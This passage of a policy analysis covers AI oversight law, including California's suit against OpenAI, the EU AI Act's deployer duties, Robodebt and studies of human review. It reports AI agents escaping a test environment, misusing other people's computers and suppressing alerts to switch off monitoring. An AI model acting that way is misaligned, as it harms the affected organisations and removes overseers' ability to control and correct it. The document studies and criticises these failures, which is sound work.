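The framework had some effect soon afterwards. In August, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on it until stronger controls were in place. OpenAI has since said that it monitors Astra's actions throughout training and evaluation and interrupts risky ones. It presents these measures as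 an application of its framework, but they also show that it could monitor its tests more closely than it had in July.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. KQED explains that developers must tell the state about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that neither the law's disclosure rules nor its enforcement rules covered the incident. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Because none of the companies had to disclose them, nobody outside the companies knows how many other escapes have gone unreported.

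### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The state's public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers the community at large and is better known from cases such as those about pollution. Attorney General Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant and the return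 of money that people and organisations lost, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from its allegedly risky conduct, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. He calls it "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew that its models could behave destructively and deceptively and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He claims that in the preceding weeks the company "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI allegedly told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details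 of every incident.

The other half of the case concerns OpenAI's assurances to the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Bonta claims that these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI did not follow its own policies. Boone reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

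OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI has made an extensive and open effort since the incident to understand and deal with misaligned behaviour. It has published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying and disclosing such behaviour. OpenAI also says it has cooperated constructively with the attorney general and will keep doing so.

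The allegations are unproven, and the two sides disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different failures. If staff saw that agents had escaped and carried on testing, they consciously disregarded a red flag, which is close to bad faith. If nobody saw the signs because the monitoring was poor, OpenAI was at worst negligent, unless it had deliberately avoided looking. A shareholder suing the directors in Delaware would have to prove the more serious failure, but Bonta may not have to, because the Unfair Competition Law does not generally require proof that a company intended to do wrong.

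OpenAI's point about other labs is true, and it weakens the suggestion that the company was unusually reckless. But it is less convincing as a defence, because if every lab knew that models try to escape from tests, each had more reason to check its test environment and watch what happened there. OpenAI's efforts since July are evidence of good faith from then on, but they don't settle whether it was trying hard enough before.

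Which laws the state uses matters for developers generally. SB 53 holds a company to its published framework and caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Under the older laws, the state can argue that the conduct was unacceptable whatever the framework promised, so a carefully worded framework may protect a developer less than it hoped. Penalties under those laws are small individually but can add up if a court counts many violations.

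### Can companies be held to rules they write themselves?

Developers know their models better than any regulator does, and the technology changes faster than legislation. For these reasons, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a first step. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, government bodies check their claims, and over time the state learns enough to write better rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has also argued that leaving methods largely to companies may be a strength of the law.

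The method also makes violations easier to prove. To show that a company acted unreasonably, a regulator has to win an argument about what good practice is. But if the company promised in writing to run a particular test before release, the regulator only has to show that the company did not run it.

That advantage disappears when the promise is vague or the company can reinterpret it. Gallagher gives several examples besides GPT-5.3-Codex. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the rule did not apply to coding models. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations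 after a material increase in performance, but Google at first relied on its evaluations of the older model. When the Midas Project asked again, Google said it had carried out additional evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe.

These examples come from a group that campaigns against the companies, and each company had an explanation. But in every case, the company that wanted to release the model also decided what its own rule meant. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first safety policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because it could have required a commercially ruinous slowdown if a model proved too capable. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But good faith is hard to maintain under such pressure, because people can sincerely come to believe the convenient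 answer.

Making promises binding can also make them weaker. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding measures attached. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the voluntary policy's central promise to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the highest level of cyber risk in almost the same words as the *Preparedness Framework*, but leaves out the promise to halt development. Lawyers would probably advise any company to do the same, since the law penalizes companies for breaking their promises but not for promising less.

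Gallagher concludes that auditing alone will not help, because an auditor can only check a company against the standard the company has chosen. She points to accounting as a model. In the United States, an independent board of experts, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply to companies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a related arrangement in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses competing private bodies to work out how developers should achieve them.

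OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face incident, it too asked California for stricter rules. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for behavior such as breaking into computer systems, and to strengthen security requirements throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford the staff and technology, but that they might be necessary anyway. The proposal could be a good one whatever OpenAI's motive, and a legislature can exempt small firms, as the existing law does with its revenue threshold.

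State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong but thinks there is more work to do. The governor had vetoed his earlier, tougher bill, and lawmakers softened SB 53 to get it signed. The state must review the law every year, which gives it a regular chance to add requirements. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and to build its capacity to evaluate models. However, according to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent checks or minimum standards.

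Ball's objection to detailed technical rules is strongest for danger thresholds, because experts cannot yet agree on how to measure long-range autonomy, and a number written into law this year might be meaningless by next year. The objection is much weaker for basic oversight rules, because a legislature does not need to predict the next model to require that developers check whether a test environment is sealed, have someone watch a dangerous test while it runs, and report an escape even if nobody is hurt. Those three rules would have applied to OpenAI in July 2026 regardless of its own framework.

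## What must organisations that use AI do?

Developers decide how easy an AI system is to oversee, but the organisation that uses it decides who oversees it and how much time they get. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act places legal duties on deployers of high-risk systems when they make these decisions. It will apply to CV-screening systems from 2 December 2027, and a company that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

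### Article 26, step by step

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the employer must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use the tool as instructed. Suppose the vendor instructs employers to use the tool only for nursing and care jobs, not to treat any score as a pass mark, and to have a trained recruiter read every CV the tool would reject. An employer that uses it to hire accountants, or hides every applicant who scores below 60, is ignoring those instructions. Emailing the manual to recruiters is unlikely to be enough. The employer could remove the score filter from the recruiters' screens, which is a technical measure, and have a manager check each month which jobs the tool is ranking, which is an organisational one.

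The employer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A competent recruiter knows what a foreign nursing qualification is worth. Training would cover the tool's weaknesses, such as how few foreign qualifications the vendor tested it on. Authority means the recruiter can move an applicant up the list, and someone they can reach can switch the tool off. Support is the vaguest of the four, but it has to include time. A recruiter who approves two hundred rankings in a four-hour afternoon has 72 seconds for each. An employer that sets that pace would struggle to show that it had supported the recruiter, however well qualified they were.

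Deployers must also ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, as far as they control those data. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical screening tool, which extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numbers, scores how well each applicant matches the job, and produces a shortlist for recruiters, who make the final decision. The employer writes the job description. If the employer copies a demand for ten years' unbroken experience from an old advertisement, the tool may give lower scores to everyone who has taken parental leave, even though the tool itself is not faulty.

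Once the tool is running, the employer must monitor it "on the basis of the instructions for use" and pass relevant information back to the vendor, because a system can behave differently in a new workplace. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, which lost money. A second trial, with improved models and better oversight tools, went much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An employer's applicants may similarly differ from the CVs on which the vendor tested its tool. However, Gardhouse and colleagues note that the monitoring duty depends on what the instructions say. If they don't mention comparing results for different age groups, Article 26 may not oblige the employer to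 do it.

The duty gets stricter when something looks wrong. If the employer has "reason to consider" that the tool, used as instructed, may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the tool and, without undue delay, inform the vendor or distributor and the national regulator. The employer doesn't have to be certain. A report showing that hardly anyone over fifty reaches an interview would probably be reason enough, even if managers sincerely put it down to chance. A Delaware court would ask whether directors consciously disregarded the warning, which is much harder to show. Suspension is close to a duty of result, since it is easy to check whether the tool was still ranking applicants the following week. The employer therefore needs a way to hire without the tool.

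The employer must report a "serious incident" immediately to the vendor, then to any importer or distributor and the regulator. If it cannot reach the vendor, it takes on the vendor's own reporting duties. The definition, which Osborne Clarke reprints, covers deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination against older applicants could therefore be a serious incident even if nobody was physically hurt.

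The employer has to keep the tool's automatic logs for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months seems short for hiring, because a rejected applicant may learn only a year later, perhaps through someone else's lawsuit, that the tool might have discriminated. The duty covers only logs under the employer's control, so an employer whose tool runs on the vendor's servers should secure access to the logs in the contract.

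Article 26 also requires an employer to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The employer must tell applicants that it is using such a system to help make decisions about them.

Public employers have further duties. A city council may not use a high-risk system that is not registered in the EU's database. Under Article 27, it must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use and describe how it will implement human oversight. Private employers are generally exempt from that assessment, but a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must do one. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the assessment's scope too narrow. They also think a one-off or periodic assessment suits AI agents badly, because an agent's behaviour may change between assessments.

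### Does the employer have to carry out the vendor's oversight measures?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 26 leaves a large gap, because when a vendor specifies oversight measures for deployers to carry out, "deployers are not required to implement those measures in practice". They argue that the duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms, and that monitoring is passive until a risk appears. In their view, the only explicit duty about oversight is to assign it to competent people. If they are right, the employer could appoint a trained recruiter and then ignore the vendor's instruction to have that recruiter read every rejected CV.

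Article 26 does not support this reading. Paragraph 1 requires deployers to take measures to use the system according to its instructions "pursuant to paragraphs 3 and 6". Paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That freedom makes little sense unless the deployer has to implement the measures. The employer must therefore have someone read the rejected CVs, though it may choose which recruiters do so and when.

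Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include human oversight measures, so an employer that skips those measures isn't following the instructions. Where Article 27 requires an assessment, the deployer must describe how it is implementing the oversight measures "according to the instructions for use".

Gardhouse and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that the duty could be weak in practice. The Act never states in one plain sentence that deployers must carry out the measures, and paragraph 1 requires only "appropriate" steps. The vendor also writes the instructions, and a vendor that wants to sell to busy employers has a reason to ask little of them. If it recommends only "suitable human review", the employer has almost nothing definite to implement. Courts are unlikely to decide before the duties apply whether the measures are compulsory, so an employer preparing for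 December 2027 would be wise to assume that they are.

Even a conscientious vendor may find it hard to write good instructions. Some recruitment tools rely on another company's general-purpose model, and Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's software and compliance teams, argue that the vendor may not get enough technical information from that company. The employer then struggles to oversee a system that its supplier only partly understands.

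The standard measures may not work on AI agents. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, an emergency shutdown requires someone to anticipate what should trigger it, and reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has sent four hundred rejection emails. Close supervision also costs money and removes some of the benefit of using an agent, so deployers have a motive to supervise less.

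### Staff training after the 2026 amendment

The Act's rule on AI literacy, which covers deployers whether or not their systems are high-risk, became weaker in July 2026. Article 4 used to require measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. It now requires only measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and does not require any particular level.

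The old wording was already largely a duty of means, because it required deployers only to make their best efforts. But those efforts had to be aimed at ensuring that staff knew enough. If a recruiter believed that a score of 60 was a pass mark, a regulator could ask whether that recruiter knew enough and, if not, whether the employer had done its best. The new version drops the required level of knowledge and leaves a pure duty of means, so the regulator can ask only what the employer did to help its recruiters learn.

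The measures an employer takes must account for its staff's knowledge and experience, the setting, and the people on whom it will use the system. A general video about chatbots would be unlikely to meet that requirement for recruiters who use AI to rank nurses.

The amendment also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, to adopt recommendations with common objectives. For high-risk systems, the weaker wording will matter less once Article 26 applies, because overseers must then have the necessary competence and training. For other systems, Article 4 remains the Act's only general rule on training.

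### Human review in place of a label

Under Article 50, a deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must normally disclose that the text came from AI. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Suppose a local newspaper uses AI to write reports of council meetings. It must label the reports as AI-generated unless an editor checks each one and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for them. Having the newspaper's name on the website is not enough for this exception, since someone must also review or control the text. A volunteer's proofreading is not enough either if nobody takes editorial responsibility. When the exception applies, readers need not be told that AI wrote a report, but someone is answerable for its mistakes.

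The article does not specify how thorough the review must be, so an editor who skims forty reports in a morning might still claim the exception. This is a weakness, and a similar exception would be a bad idea for CV-screening, where a recruiter's approval does not take the tool out of the high-risk class. The exception is easier to defend for published text, because readers can spot an error in a news report and complain, while a rejected applicant usually never sees the ranking.

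### Rules in the United States, Canada and South Korea

US federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. They had a year to put these practices in place and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

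An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if meeting it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency has to report waivers to OMB, but it decides for itself when its work is too important for the rule to apply. Article 26 gives the employer no comparable power.

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal institutions, is clearer than the AI Act about when a person must decide. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. The system may make decisions by itself at the lower two levels, but a human being must make the final decision at the upper two, where the effects on people are likely to be difficult or impossible to reverse. Canadian officials therefore have less room to put a person where it is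 cheapest than they would under the AI Act, which leaves the choice of arrangement largely to the developer and deployer. But the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and a final human decision can still be a formality.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to private companies. For high-impact uses such as hiring and loan decisions, it requires companies to manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records of what they have done. These duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A company that uses somebody else's tool may count as a "user" with much lighter duties, so the employer in the CV example could have to do less in Seoul than in Paris. The highest administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

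### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024 Colorado passed a law closer to the European model. It imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk AI and required annual impact assessments. The state repealed it before it could take effect on 30 June 2026 (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned at the time that a pending lawsuit by xAI might delay the replacement. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date.

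The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing, loans and health care. An employer that uses the CV tool would have to give applicants clear notice of it. After turning someone down, it would have 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language. The applicant could then correct wrong personal data and ask for review by a trained person who can overturn the decision and does not simply defer to the tool. The employer would have to keep records for three years. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, notes that Colorado's privacy law generally excludes people acting in an employment context, so these rights fill a gap.

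The employer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Employers could use that phrase as an excuse not to offer reviews, but the cost will often be modest. In a hypothetical example, an employer rejects 10,000 applicants a year and one in twenty asks for a review. If each review takes ten minutes and the reviewer's time costs $30 an hour, the 500 reviews would cost about $2,500 a year.

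The larger weakness is that the new law delays most human oversight until after the decision. The vendor must supply instructions for monitoring and human review, but the employer mainly has to give notices, keep records and respect the rights of people it has turned down. A reviewer who rereads individual CVs will not discover a bias that shows only across thousands of them. An annual impact assessment under the old law might have revealed it.

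Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030 the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The attorney general's office must adopt detailed rules by 1 January. The office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026).

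For now, a Colorado employer that makes an honest attempt and falls short has little to fear. This resembles the Delaware test for directors, but it depends on a policy the attorney general can change. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects to this uncertainty. The Chamber wants the policy written into the rules, or at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. A delay would help companies prepare, but applicants would wait another year for the right to a review.

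California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day and take nearly the opposite approach to human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover only technology that a business uses to make significant decisions without human involvement. They don't apply to an employer whose recruiter analyses the tool's output and can change the result. This encourages employers to give recruiters a real role, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate that role.

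### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people it believed it had overpaid. The scheme involved no machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. If the figures differed and the person couldn't supply old payslips or bank statements, the scheme used the averaged income to calculate a debt.

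Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and correctly claimed benefits for the other six months, when they earned nothing. The formula assigns them A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so they appear to have hidden income throughout their unemployment. Staff had previously done more to check such discrepancies, for instance by asking employers for records. Robodebt largely left recipients to prove they owed nothing.

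The government demanded more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people in this way, and collected around A$750 million before it had to give the money back. In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after learning of their debts.

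The Commission traced a series of warnings. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. An appeal would have tested the method more publicly, but the government did not appeal and kept using averages. In 2018 an outside law firm produced a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, and officials never had the firm finalise it. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

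Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had received advice that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet stated that it would not. The Commission found that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he had not asked why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding.

A careful official reviewing individual debts could not have fixed Robodebt, because the formula was unlawful. Senior officials and ministers could have stopped it, and the evidence came from lawyers, tribunals and complaints rather than from the software. An employer that watches only its CV tool's dashboard could likewise miss evidence from outside the software. Letters from rejected applicants and a lost employment tribunal case are also reasons to consider whether the tool is causing harm.

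Robodebt would probably fall outside the EU's AI Act, because it applied a formula that people had written and inferred nothing. Canada's directive covers any technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgement, including simple rules, so a Canadian department would have had to assess a similar scheme before using it. The Canadian definition suits a duty of oversight better, because someone who receives a false demand for A$5,000 needs a person who can stop the system, whether the system learned its rule from data or a civil servant wrote it.

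## Can the person assigned to oversee actually do it?

The AI Act will require an employer to appoint a capable overseer for its CV-screening tool. Researchers can test whether such a person would catch the tool's mistakes. They typically show people AI output with known errors and count how many they notice. Most results are discouraging, although oversight has worked in some settings.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

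*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argues that a person can do this only under four conditions.

- **Causal power:** the overseer can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives no causal power, and neither does a workplace that ignores what the overseer reports.
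- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the system, the risk and the possible interventions to choose the right one. This doesn't require perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Watching a fleet of self-driving cars may be so dull that an ordinary person's mind can't help wandering.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to do the job properly. A racist who oversees a university admissions system might use the override to push down applicants of colour. That person has power, knowledge and self-control, and uses them to do harm.

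Of the four conditions, only fitting intentions are about good faith. Sterz and colleagues argue that the other three together make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. A sincere recruiter can therefore fail because the vendor hid the relevant information or the employer disabled the override. Good faith overlaps with self-control when a lapse is a choice, as when a recruiter watches football while approving rankings instead of really trying to oversee them.

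Working conditions also affect what people intend. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. Having to justify each override in writing may make an overseer more careful, but it may also discourage someone who suspects a mistake but can't prove it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a motivating and satisfying job could make fitting intentions more likely, though designers may not be able to stop people who mean harm.

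### What the reviews found

Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what such policies ask. Green also concluded that the policies give a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for harm. Green proposed that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved the plan through a democratic process. Few of the laws now in force require evidence that the planned oversight works.

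*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides a broader test by combining the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians consider small. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, as a recruiter does.

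How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better at the task. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the same researchers asked people to classify pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine.

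This is awkward for oversight, because organisations often buy AI for tasks it does better than their staff, and those staff then have to find its mistakes.

Results with newer AI are not much better. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. As of 26 October, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. The agents may have misread some papers, and the human checks were small, but the pattern matches the earlier review, which used almost entirely different studies.

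Neither review measures oversight directly. Both compare average performance, but an overseer may be there to stop a rare and serious mistake. A doctor who slightly lowers a diagnostic tool's average accuracy could still be worth having if she prevents one fatal overdose a year. She can do that only if she notices the overdose, so experiments with deliberate errors or known biases are more informative.

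### Professionals and biased recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for a large experiment of this kind, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose between two job or loan applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they would repay money.

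Some professionals chose without AI help. Others received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic.

The warning made no difference. Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Without AI they had tended to favour women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

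Automation bias, in the sense of blind acceptance, doesn't explain this result, because even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people were reluctant to follow either system and partly overrode it to suit their own preferences. Advice that influences each decision only a little can still make the overall outcome discriminatory.

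Participants could reject every recommendation and knew about the bias, so they had causal power and much of the relevant knowledge. But their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and most would have earned more by following the AI every time, even when it was the discriminatory one. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

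The experiment is therefore strong evidence that appointing a reviewer does not, by itself, stop discrimination. It is weaker evidence about reviewers whose employers tell them to prevent discrimination and reward them for doing so. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and may even perpetuate discrimination.

A 2025 University of Washington study of hiring, *No Thoughts Just AI*, found a stronger effect. According to *BiasLab* (2026), people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, which is the highest rate rather than the average. People without AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

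Noticing an error doesn't guarantee that someone will act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 51% of false positives, where the AI reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of false negatives, where it missed something. The experts had also rated the videos themselves, and after seeing the AI's assessments they changed their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so their disagreement with the AI had little effect on their final judgement.

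### When oversight works

Green noted that child-welfare staff were an exception to the generally poor record, overriding many of an algorithm's errors. Such staff usually have their own information about a family that they can check a score against. Similarly, people in the bird experiment had more knowledge about the pictures than the AI did.

Oversight can also work when a person decides only the cases where the system's answer is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of possible answers that very probably includes the correct one. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. On some tasks, people who chose from this set were more accurate than people who chose freely.

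The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results. This finding was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Sterz and colleagues report that systems that make people think about a case themselves first partly counter the influence of the machine's answer, although people like these systems less. A recruiter, for example, might read an applicant's work history and form a view before seeing the tool's score.

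*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) concludes in its subtitle that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. Three expert reviewers assessed 280 runs of an AI research process without knowing which set-up had produced which result. In one set-up, a human researcher could refuse to approve a study for publication after finding a flaw in its design. Such a refusal counted as a success, because the purpose was to keep unreliable claims from being published.

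That is a sensible way to score a safeguard, but it favors overseers who are allowed to produce nothing, and many are not. A recruiter with a vacancy to fill by Friday, for example, has less freedom to do that. An overseer who claimed to find flaws in every study would also score well, so a full assessment would need to count how much sound work the overseer rejected.

### Four hundred recommendations in a day

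At 72 seconds per ranking, the recruiter would review 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day without breaks.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a simple formula for the errors that get through. If *V* is the number of outputs, *p* the share that are wrong and *d* the share of errors that the reviewer catches, then:

errors that pass = *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

The following table applies it to the recruiter's day. All the error and detection rates are invented.

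| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors per day | Errors that pass if the recruiter catches 80% | If the recruiter catches 40% | If the recruiter catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 20 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 24 | 36 |

With an error rate of 5% and a detection rate of 40%, the reviewer misses 12 errors each day, or 2,640 over a working year of 220 days. The detection rate can also drop, since *Flow-by-Flow* reports that reviewers become more lenient and less reliable when they have less time for each item.

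Managers usually see only the errors that the recruiter catches. In this example the recruiter catches eight a day. Suppose a software update doubles the tool's error rate to 10%, and a heavier workload cuts the recruiter's detection rate to 20%. The recruiter still catches eight errors a day, so a manager who counts corrections would not notice that the number missed has risen from 12 to 32.

False alarms are also a problem. If the tool were wrong 5% of the time, a recruiter who performed like the experts in *EduPanel* would catch about nine of the 20 errors and object to 38 of the 380 correct recommendations, so about four in five objections would be mistaken. An employer that saw these figures might decide that the recruiter overrides the tool too often, even though each error caught is valuable.

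Reading 400 recommendations more carefully, at five minutes each, would take more than 33 hours, or over four recruiters working all day. One recruiter could read 96 of them properly in an eight-hour day. The employer would have to decide which ones, perhaps the applicants the tool recommends rejecting on narrow grounds plus a random sample of the rest. That would probably be better than 400 quick glances, but the recruiter normally can't make that choice alone.

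### Approving what an agent does

AI agents can require approval far more often than a CV-ranking tool does. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can prompt its user for permission before running a command. A developer may get hundreds of these prompts a day, often in the middle of other work. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approved 93% of them, and by August 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

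A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't checking, because most commands are safe. To test whether people check, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

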